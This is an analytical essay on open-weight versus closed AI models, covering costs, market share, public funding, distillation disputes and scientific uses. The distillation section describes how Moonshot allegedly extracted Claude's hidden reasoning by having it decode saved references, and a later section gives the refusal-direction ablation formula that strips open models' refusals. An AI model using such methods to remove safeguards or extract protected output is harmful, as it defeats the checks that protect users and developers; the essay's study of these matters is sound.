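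Meta may be an example of his point. It makes its money from advertising, so cheap AI models do it little harm, but they hurt companies that make their money selling models. In 2023 Kevin Xu, an analyst of Chinese technology, explained Meta's release of Llama this way, describing open source as a way to leave competitors "moatless". This is an outsider's reading of Meta's motives, but the company's later behaviour fits it fairly well. By June 2026 Meta had pulled back from its open strategy, according to *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest* (Dotan, 2026). In October it kept its new frontier model closed and published the weights of another model.

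DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talks mostly about reputation. He said in 2024 that open source was more cultural than commercial, and that contributing to it "earns us respect". DeepSeek grew out of an investment firm, High-Flyer, so it was probably under less pressure than most start-ups to make money from its models.

The Chinese state has an interest in open release because it wants other countries to depend less on American AI. In July 2026, Xi Jinping announced a 29-country body for cooperation on AI. Provinces pay for 20–50% of the cloud computing that companies use to train models, and state funds invest in AI start-ups. But Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the state contributed to DeepSeek's breakthrough. In their account, the government chose to encourage more releases after it saw how well the rest of the world received the model. They expect it to start restricting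 releases around late 2028, once foreign users depend on Chinese technology. That date is speculative, but the general point seems right. Nearly all of these motives depend on circumstances, and a company or government could stop publishing models if those circumstances change.

Another common explanation is that US export controls leave Chinese companies without enough chips to serve their own customers, so they let others host the models. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this explanation because Alibaba, which has the most computing capacity of any Chinese cloud company, also publishes the most models, while smaller start-ups often tried to stay closed first. This is a good argument about Alibaba, but a chip shortage could still matter to a company like Moonshot.

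Companies that only make models have the hardest time earning money from open weights. Tsai made this point in 2026, contrasting them with companies like his own that also sell cloud services and applications. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight developers report trouble raising capital because their main product is free. Dotan found investors enthusiastic about open-source start-ups in June 2026, but thought it far from clear who would make money from them.

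### When self-hosting saves money

For a buyer, weights are free but computers are not. Self-hosting has a fixed monthly cost for machines and for the staff who look after them, and it pays once the savings on each token add up to more than that:

break-even volume = fixed monthly cost / (price of the service per token − own running cost per token)

The formula also works for whole tasks, for which AISI published prices in July 2026. This example uses an invented self-hosting cost of $40,000 a month. It also sets the cost of each extra task at zero, which favours self-hosting.

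| Service that self-hosting would replace | Price per task | Tasks a month to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | About 2,600 |
| GLM-5.2, hosted by someone else | $6.12 | About 6,500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, hosted by someone else | $0.28 | About 143,000 |

AISI's tasks were hacking exercises, and it did not measure all three prices on the same tasks, so an ordinary business would pay different prices. But a company with 500 such tasks a month would pay Anthropic about $7,600, less than a fifth of the cost of self-hosting, even though the closed model's price per task is much higher.

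Most of the saving also comes from changing the model rather than owning the computers. A company that moves from Opus 4.6 to a hosted copy of GLM-5.2 saves $9.05 per task from the first task, with no fixed cost. The case for self-hosting then depends on how much more it would save, and that amount shrinks as the hosted service gets cheaper. A host can spread the cost of a machine over many customers and keep it busy day and night, while a single company pays for its idle hours. If a machine reaches its capacity before the break-even volume, the company has to add another, and at that price self-hosting never saves money.

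Long contracts add to the risk. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* notes that a start-up that wants 1,000 graphics processors (the chips that run most AI models) often has to commit for two or three years to get a low price. Before the contract ends, better models may need different hardware. In December The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, so the fixed cost could fall. Some organisations will self-host even at a loss because they cannot let their data leave their premises.

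### Do open-weight models take customers or create them?

Nagle and Yue (2025) and Demirer and colleagues (2025), both cited in Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), found that open-weight models cost 70–90% less to use than closed models of similar ability. Demirer and colleagues also found that open-weight models' share of one marketplace moved with their relative price and ability, so at least some buyers treated the two kinds as substitutes.

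Open-weight models have since taken a much larger share of usage. The best figures come from the marketplace OpenRouter:

| Date | Measure | Share of tokens | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Chinese open models, all users | 1.2% | Kotasthane and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | Chinese open models, all users | Nearly 30% | Kotasthane and colleagues |
| June 2026 | All Chinese models, all users | Over 50% | Forkast |
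| July 2026 | Chinese open-weight models, US companies | Over 60% | Foundation Capital |

The June figure, from the news site Forkast, includes any closed Chinese models. The July figure is from *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* by Foundation Capital, which invests in start-ups, which benefit from cheap models. Developers have also come to rely on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, when they build their own. *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, by Sequoia Capital, also an investor, reports that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

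These shares overstate how much spending has shifted to open-weight models. OpenRouter makes it easy to compare prices and switch models, so it attracts people who want to do so. Large companies often buy directly from closed developers instead. Tokens from open-weight models are also cheap. If they made up 60% of all tokens and cost 70–90% less than the others, they would account for only 13–31% of spending.

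Closed developers have also grown. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by more than $15 billion in a year when open-weight models were gaining share on OpenRouter. This is consistent with Huang's claim that open models introduce more people to AI, many of whom go on to pay for a closed service, but it does not prove it. Without open-weight models, demand for AI might have grown just as fast, and closed developers might have earned even more.

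Investors initially took the opposite view from Huang. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, technology shares lost about $1 trillion. Chip shares fell again after the release of Kimi K3. If open models simply increased demand for computing, Nvidia's shares should have risen. Investors seem to have been wrong about DeepSeek, since Anthropic was paying a high price for scarce computing a year and a half later. It is harder to say they were wrong about Kimi, given the unsold servers in December.

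Björkegren compared US long-term bond yields in the 15 trading days before and after each of 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. These yields are the interest rates investors get for lending over many years, and they tend to rise when people expect faster growth or more borrowing. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open-weight release. Neither the model's quality nor whether an open-weight model was Chinese made a clear difference.

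One possible reason is that open-weight models lead many companies to borrow and invest in their own AI systems, while investors expect the gains from closed models to go to a few developers. If so, open-weight models enlarge the market. But the study cannot separate this from other explanations. The sample is small, many of the 15-day windows overlap, and the rise around open-weight releases is less certain than the difference between open-weight and closed releases. Companies might also time the two kinds of release differently. Björkegren, who has an advisory fellowship at a Microsoft institute, acknowledges that the results rest on little data. The results also provide little information about whether a particular customer will switch.

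Customers are replacing closed models with open-weight ones, especially for routine work, and closed developers have had to cut some prices. But so far the market has grown fast enough that Anthropic could lose this business and still multiply its revenue. OpenAI did not grow in the autumn, which shows that growth is not guaranteed, but it may have lost customers to Anthropic rather than to open-weight models.

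### Should the US government pay for open-weight models?

Hedlin proposes that the US government promise in advance to pay for frontier open-weight models from American developers. The government would set objective performance and safety criteria and pay a fixed sum to any developer whose model met them. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies, so it would have no stake in which of them won. Hedlin thinks the programme would need tens of billions of dollars. A credible promise could help developers raise private money immediately, because investors would know that a successful model had a buyer.

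Open-weight developers cannot charge most of the people who benefit from their models, so they will tend to invest less than the models' total value would justify. Public funding addresses this problem, and paying it on delivery means taxpayers do not lose money on failed projects, although developers still have to find the money for training first.

The hard part is deciding what the government should pay for. Donors used a similar commitment to get pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries, and how much they paid depended on how many doses those countries ordered. An open-weight model has no sales to count, so the government would have to rely on tests. Developers can tune a model for a known test, and a target that looks demanding when the government signs the contract could be ordinary by the time someone meets it. Private tests and a target that moves with the best closed model would help,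 but developers would then be less certain of being paid, which would make the commitment less useful for raising money.

The right amount is also unclear. $20 billion would pay for a hundred models at $200 million each, or ten at the $2 billion each used in the earlier illustration. A sum that large might also replace money that companies such as Nvidia would have spent anyway. Closed developers could object that the state was paying to shorten the lag during which they recover their costs, and a shorter lag might reduce private investment in the most capable models. Chinese developers would also benefit from the programme, since anyone can download the weights.

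Safety is the most serious objection, because the government would be paying developers to release capable models that nobody can recall. Hedlin answers that Chinese developers will supply such models anyway, and that American ones could have better safeguards. That argument is reasonable for a model that adds little to what people can already download, but much weaker for one clearly ahead of every other open-weight model, which a prize for frontier performance would encourage. The prize criteria would need to let the government pay for a model and still decide not to publish it.

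Cheaper support is possible. Interconnects discusses a White House plan to make it easier for small groups to rent large numbers of chips without signing long contracts. It also notes that US companies can now treat AI training costs as research spending for tax purposes, though this mostly helps large companies. These measures would help universities and start-ups that adapt existing models, but neither would pay for a frontier model.

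## What do open and closed models take from each other?

Developers of open-weight models train them partly on closed models' answers. Closed developers use methods, software and sometimes whole models that others have published. Most of the dispute is about training on closed models' answers, because closed developers forbid competitors to do it.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company that wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs might send thousands of bugs to the teacher, asking for the reasoning as well as the fix. It would then run the fixes, throw away the answers that fail, and fine-tune the student on the rest. For each token in the teacher's answers, the training software adjusts the student's weights to make that token more likely. The error it reduces is −log(q), where q is the probability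 that the student gave to the teacher's token. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the error falls from 2.3 to 0.7.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that "distillation" used to mean something narrower. The student model learned to match all the probabilities that the teacher gave to possible answers, not just the answer it chose. Anyone with the teacher's weights can still do this, but API customers usually see only the chosen words. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert raises the possibility that this is one reason open-weight models are easier to distil from.

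A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria so it could use the grades as rewards in training. A student trained this way learns from its own answers and doesn't have to imitate the teacher's.

Reasoning transfers well from one model to another. For its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had written. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems from a hard mathematics competition for school students. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it solved 47%.

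Distillation does not replace pre-training. Sequoia Capital describes it as a cheaper way to close the last gap between a strong base model and a nearly frontier one. Distillation also does not transfer the original model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

When a model is trained on a closed model's answers, the closed model's filters keep some dangerous answers out of the training data. The Decoder gave this as the reason Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. But Anthropic found in its own experiments that a model distilled this way could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contained little about either, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic gave no figures, and the finding supports its case for restrictions.

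### The accusations and the evidence

The accusations are about covert, large-scale copying, and hardly anyone objects to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it legitimate and notes that developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. The July open letter also defends it, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration supports "legitimate" distillation.

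OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. In a February 2026 memo, it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In the same memo, quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid the source, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

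Anthropic has published the most detail, accusing three Chinese companies in February and seven in September. An "exchange" here means one request and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
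| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

The table is a poor guide to which company copied most, because the periods differ and not every exchange became training data. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its software for developing models, and Z.ai used it to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

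Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers that ran thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. It traced the companies through internet addresses, payment patterns and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

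The September report also describes how Moonshot extracted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic hides to make copying harder. Claude's API returns a coded reference in place of the full reasoning. Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and prompted Claude to turn them back into text. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and giving the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Some contained passwords and other confidential data, so customers who had avoided an American service may have had that data sent to one.

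This evidence is fairly specific, but it comes from Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory. CyberScoop quotes the agencies describing "systematic extraction" from American models. Their support makes the general charge more credible, although they may have relied partly on the companies' own data.

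Chinese replies mostly defend distillation or question the accusers' motives. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that distillation was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later named SenseTime among the seven.

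### The dispute over Kimi K3

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on 22 July 2026 that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, which Moonshot had launched six days earlier (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). In Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026), researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for this claim and to K3's technical innovations.

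Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Xia joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. But the accusation could be true even if K3 took longer to build, because a company can pre-train a model for months and then train it on another model's answers near the end. The 1 July date also seems too late, since Fable was available in June before export controls took it offline. Xia's argument still makes it unlikely that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable.

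Anthropic's September report only partly supports Kratsios. In it, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of training on Claude's reasoning in the months around K3's launch, but the case described involves Opus, an older and weaker line of models, and doesn't mention Fable. If Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot was distilling Claude, but the public evidence that it distilled Fable for K3 is much weaker.

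### How much does distillation explain?

Nobody has reliably measured how much of open-weight models' progress comes from distillation. A good test would be to train the same large base model twice, once with a closed model's answers and once without, and compare the two. That would be expensive, and the companies that could do it cheaply have no reason to publish the results.

DeepSeek's R1 experiment is a small version of this test. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges were almost 30 times the number of examples DeepSeek used, so a small fraction of them could have made a real difference. But a frontier-sized student model starts much stronger than a 32-billion-parameter one and probably has less to gain. Anthropic says distillation brought "significant uplift" in its own tests with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it again gives no figures.

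How much Chinese developers' progress depends on distilling American models is a matter of judgement, and opinions differ. Anthropic wrote in February that their rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. The AI researcher Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks distillation helps a model start reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, argues that Kimi K3 came too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, and would most affect independent companies that lack the data of companies like Xiaomi or ByteDance.

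Kratsios expects more lasting damage, arguing in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves. The next year may partly test this. Anthropic now requires some suspicious users to prove their identity, and since Fable 5.1 it has stopped new API accounts from editing the text that comes before Claude's reasoning, a common way of extracting that reasoning. If such defences work and distillation matters a lot, the capability lag should grow.

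They may not work, though. A request to analyse some data looks the same from a distiller as from an analyst, and the difference shows only across thousands of similar requests from many accounts. Blocking one model can also send distillers to another. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model.

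### What closed developers take from open ones

In 2024 DeepSeek published a training method called group relative policy optimization. The model being trained answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. This removes the need for a second model to estimate how good each answer should be. The French company Mistral used a modified version of the method to train Magistral Medium, a reasoning model that it sold in 2025 without publishing the weights.

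Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, uses vLLM, open-source software that lets one set of chips serve many users efficiently. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley developed vLLM, and one of its first uses was to run Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot. Vicuna's developers had trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, a closed model.

Some companies build closed products on another developer's open weights. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity announced a new version of Sonar, the model behind its answers, made by further training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Perplexity did not have to pay for Llama's pre-training, and its customers cannot download the new model.

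OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not among these companies, publish little about how they train their models. They can use the same papers and software, as well as research that depends on access to weights, but it is hard to say how much open-weight developers' work contributed to their best models.

### Is distillation free-riding?

Closed developers complain that they pay to discover how to make a model reason well, and a competitor then gets much of the result by paying only for the model's answers. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $15 million at an assumed 10 cents each, while developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions. If the competitor publishes its weights, the closed developer also has less time to recover its costs.

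One defence of distillation is that every developer learns from its rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes copying innovations as a way for developers with less computing to keep up, and credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models, reasoning models and scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing and data. Beren sees no fundamental difference between what Chinese and Western developers do. But a company that reads about an idea still has to make it work, whereas a distiller copies the behaviour of a finished model. Using fake accounts and stolen cards is also hard to defend as ordinary learning.

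Critics also point out that closed developers trained on other people's writing, often without permission. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. The settlement makes it awkward for Anthropic to object on moral grounds, but it does not answer the economic objection. If copying reduces the reward for writing books, it can also reduce the reward for building frontier models.

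The examples of Mistral, Amazon and Perplexity show that benefits do flow back, but often not to the companies whose models Chinese developers copied. DeepSeek's published methods may be worth more to the industry than the answers it took, though that would do little to reassure Anthropic's investors.

### Selling the right to distil

Sequoia Capital thinks the present rules disadvantage American developers. Thinking Machines, an American company, pre-trained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This was legal, but the terms for Claude and GPT would have forbidden using data from those models in the same way. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, some of what Inkling learned may have come from an American model through a Chinese one.

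Sequoia proposes that closed developers sell training rights to approved companies in the United States and allied countries. Sellers could offer an older model or only certain skills, charge by use, audit buyers and exclude the most sensitive biology and hacking. If developers refused to sell, the government could eventually make such sales a condition of major federal contracts. Some start-ups that Sequoia invests in could become buyers.

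Licensing distillation could help American open-weight models catch up with Chinese ones and give closed developers some income, but the price would be high. In the earlier illustration, each month's lead was worth $500 million to a closed developer, so a licence that let an open-weight model catch up one month sooner would have to bring in at least that much from all buyers together. That is more than twice the cost of training a frontier open-weight model. A licence for an older model would cost the seller less, but by then buyers could distil a Chinese open-weight model of similar ability for free. The most likely buyers are therefore companies that want to avoid Chinese models.

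Closed developers would probably object most strongly to compulsory sales, since they would have to help train their competitors. Security officials could object that a buyer who publishes its model's weights also gives them to Chinese developers, who can then distil that model instead of the original. A ban on publication would prevent this but exclude the open-weight developers whom the proposal is partly meant to help. Companies outside the approved countries would gain nothing until someone published a model. Some supporters of open models may not accept that anyone should need a licence to learn from a model's answers.

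## What does each contribute to science?

Closed models produced some of the most striking scientific results of late 2026. These were in mathematics, where anyone can check a proof without access to the model that helped find it. Open-weight models matter more in fields such as biology, where the model is often a research tool that scientists need to keep, adapt and examine internally.

### Proofs from closed models

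The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, and many results about the spread of prime numbers depend on it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

Alpöge's part was large. In the announcement, which Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re: Riemann*, he says he combined two quite different ideas and found the right setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof alone.

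Volunteers checked Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how. Experts had already vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) adds that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

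Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but not why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that no human has read the whole proof, and *« C’était une blague »* (Le Fil IA, 2026) reports that Alpöge himself admits the code is full of junk. Other mathematicians will have to extract the proof's ideas before they can use them elsewhere.

Twelve days later Anthropic published a result that needed less human help. A rotation of ordinary space maps one line, its axis, onto itself. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operation on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must also map some smaller subspace into itself. An internal Claude model constructed an operation that maps no such subspace into itself. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read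 and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The auditors rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through three checkers. They also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, since mathematicians already had counterexamples for a broader class of spaces.

Unreleased Claude models also produced Anthropic's November results on lattice cryptography, as Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. This type of encryption relies on geometric problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured versions of these problems. If the number of structured blocks stays fixed, the algorithm's running time grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of each block. Ignoring other factors, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises n^(log₂ n) from 2^64 to 2^81 steps, while an algorithm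 that takes 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512.

However, the other factors are enormous. Anthropic shared the results with outside cryptographers two weeks before publication. They concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking even the smallest versions of the current US standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The standards also keep n at 256 and add blocks to gain security, so the slow growth in n does not help an attacker much.

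Outsiders can check these answers, but they cannot ask an unreleased model their own questions, so the developer chooses the problems. It may also withhold what it finds. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) found other weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. However, checking Anthropic's proofs depended on Lean and its library Mathlib, which anyone can use for free and volunteers help maintain.

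### Protein structure: open, closed and open again

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes. The shape largely determines what a protein does and which drugs can attach to it. In 2021, Google DeepMind published the code and weights of AlphaFold 2, which predicts these shapes. In May 2024, it described AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules such as drugs, but it did not publish the code or weights with the description.

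Researchers could at first use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, for non-commercial work, with a daily limit and a short list of permitted small molecules. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter objecting that they could not test the paper's claims or build on them. DeepMind had a commercial reason for the limits, because its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold 3 to design drugs. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code and offered the weights to academics on request, but still did not permit commercial use.

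That same month, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1. They reported that it was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3 and let anyone use it, including companies. They were only six months behind because DeepMind's paper had described the method in detail and most of the training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. This open-weight model therefore benefited greatly from a restricted one, though the researchers did not need to train it on AlphaFold 3's outputs.

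Boltz-2 followed in June 2025 and also predicted how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. Chemists can estimate this by simulating the movement of atoms, which takes hours for each molecule. On one standard test, Boltz-2's predictions had a correlation of about 0.62 with laboratory measurements, similar to that of an open-source simulation method, and Boltz-2 was more than 1,000 times faster. It did much worse on private data when Recursion, a drug company that had helped develop it, tested it on eight of the company's own sets of measurements. It did well on three.

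The leading drug-design systems have since become closed again:

| System | Date | Detailed method published? | Who can get the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | Yes | Nobody at first, then academics on request |
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | Yes | Anyone |
| Chai-2 | June 2025 | No | Nobody outside the company |
| Isomorphic's drug design engine | February 2026 | No | Nobody outside the company |

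Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released the weights of its first model but kept its second, which designs antibodies, closed. The company tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found that half of the targets had at least one design that worked. Isomorphic reported that its engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how proteins and drug-like molecules fit together. Both companies want to make money from drug discovery, and outsiders cannot rerun their tests.

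Open developers may take longer to match these systems than they took with AlphaFold 3, since they have no detailed paper to work from. But they are still building open models. The Boltz team's BoltzGen, an open protein-design model from October 2025, produced strong binders for six of nine unfamiliar targets. These targets differed from Chai's, so the two success rates are weak evidence of which system is better.

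### A genome model

Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute released with Nvidia and several universities in February 2025, learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA by predicting each next letter. To judge a mutation, a researcher can compare how probable the model finds the DNA with and without it:

score = log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence)

A strongly negative score means the mutation breaks patterns that evolution has tended to preserve, so it is more likely to be harmful. Arc reported more than 90% accuracy in separating harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Arc also trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a sequence, and this classifier did better than the raw score. Outsiders can build such a classifier only if they have access to those activations.

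Arc published the training data and code as well as the weights. To limit misuse, it left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. Researchers at Arc and Stanford later fine-tuned Evo models on a family of viruses that infect bacteria, and used the models to design about 300 complete genomes. Sixteen produced working viruses in the laboratory. This is a stronger result than a benchmark score because the designs had to work in living cells.

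### Why a laboratory may need the weights

Repeating an experiment requires access to the same model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that about a hundred research papers had used. After complaints it kept Codex available to researchers, but that was OpenAI's decision. The US Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* says the department's laboratories may need to preserve one version of a model for years and work without permanently depending on an outside API. Downloaded weights make this possible, but the same weights can give slightly different answers on different hardware or software, so researchers also have to record the hardware and software they used.

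A laboratory may also want to train a model on data it cannot share, because a model trained on public data can fail on a company's own molecules, as Boltz-2's results at Recursion show. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson joined a project to improve OpenFold3, another open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, using their private protein structures. Each company trains a copy on its own computers and shares only the changes to the weights, which the project combines. A closed developer could offer something similar, but it would set the terms.

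Studying a model's internals is the clearest case, because an ordinary API does not expose them. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues studied how 13 open-weight chat models refuse harmful requests. They recorded the activations while each model read harmful requests and while it read harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction, r. The researchers then removed the part of every activation x that lay along r:

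x′ = x − (x · r) r

The models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When the researchers instead added r to the activations, the models refused harmless ones. The study gave safety researchers a simple account of how refusals work and why they break so easily, but it also gave attackers an easy way to remove them.

Closed developers can do such research on their own models, and Anthropic publishes a good deal of it. But these developers choose what to study and publish, and outsiders cannot repeat the work on the same model. Independent safety researchers mostly have to work on open-weight models, and their findings may not carry over to the most capable closed models, which many people worry about most.

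### When weights are not enough

Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) makes the case for releasing more than a model's weights. James Landay, who directs the university's institute for human-centred AI, calls publishing weights alone "open distribution". Researchers can run a model released this way, but they cannot study how its training data shaped its cultural assumptions or check how fairly that data represents different groups. He wants developers to release the code, the tools and either the training data or a thorough account of it that outsiders can audit.

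Ai2 built a tool that searches the training data of Olmo, its fully open model family, for passages that match a model's answers word for word. This can help researchers tell whether the model worked out an answer or had seen it before, which matters when they use test questions to measure reasoning.

Ai2 also publishes copies of the model from different stages of training. Springer and colleagues (2025) used these to test whether more pre-training always helps. They fine-tuned two copies of a small Olmo model, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and a later one trained on 3 trillion. The later copy did more than 2% worse on several standard tests. They could not have made this comparison with only the final weights.

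Landay also argues that radical innovation depends on open science, because major advances such as the transformer, the design behind most language models, came from published research. This is a good argument for publishing methods, but a developer can publish a method without releasing the model, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3. The published method made Boltz-1 possible.

Scale is a harder problem for his proposal. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 90 times as many as Olmo 3.1 32B, so researchers cannot assume that what they learn from Olmo holds for the largest models. Landay wants universities to build leading systems. Few could pay for that without a lot of public money, and his own institute could receive some of it. Publishing the training data can also raise copyright and privacy problems that publishing weights does not. Evo 2 and Boltz-1 largely avoided these problems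 because their fields had already built public archives.

### The Genesis Open Models Initiative

The US government has begun to support open-weight models for science. On 7 August, the Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce models that researchers can adapt to fields such as materials, fusion and biology. The initiative is part of the Genesis Mission, which connects the department's 17 national laboratories and aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

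At launch, the only listed industry partner was Arcee AI, an American company that develops open-weight models and would gain from government adoption of them. Arcee is leading development of the first model, Genesis-Science-1, while the laboratories supply scientific material. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a system that completes scientific computing tasks and keeps a reproducible record of its work.

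The department asked universities, companies and laboratories for text, code and data for the earlier stages of training, and for worked examples, practice tasks and tests for post-training. The first deadline for training data came only a week after the launch, which favoured groups with material ready, but the department expects new rounds every three months. Contributors set the terms for handling their material, so Genesis-Science-1 may not meet Landay's standard if some of them refuse to let it be published.

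The launch announcement gives neither a budget for the open models nor any test results. The department's announced funding is for the wider mission. Its call for research proposals offered $293.76 million, and the department counted 297 projects in the mission's first year. According to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (2026), AI companies pledged another $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits. The contributors include OpenAI and Anthropic, so the mission will probably use closed models alongside its own open models. In Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), the mission's director, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

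### Are general closed models overtaking specialised open ones?

IFP, a Washington think tank, sees the Genesis Mission's list of challenges as evidence that scientists will still need specialised open models, even if a closed model can prove the Riemann hypothesis. It argues that the goals require more than off-the-shelf language models. Some involve detailed simulations of reactors and the power grid.

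One direct comparison comes from chemistry. In June 2025 the non-profit FutureHouse released ether0, an open-weight model built by training a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 640,000 chemistry problems. On tasks such as designing a molecule with given properties, ether0 beat both the leading general models of the time and human chemists. FutureHouse had trained ether0 on the same kinds of task as those in the test, while the general models had not practised them in the same way. The result is a fair demonstration of what specialisation can do, but general models have improved enormously since, so it is weak evidence of which would do better today.

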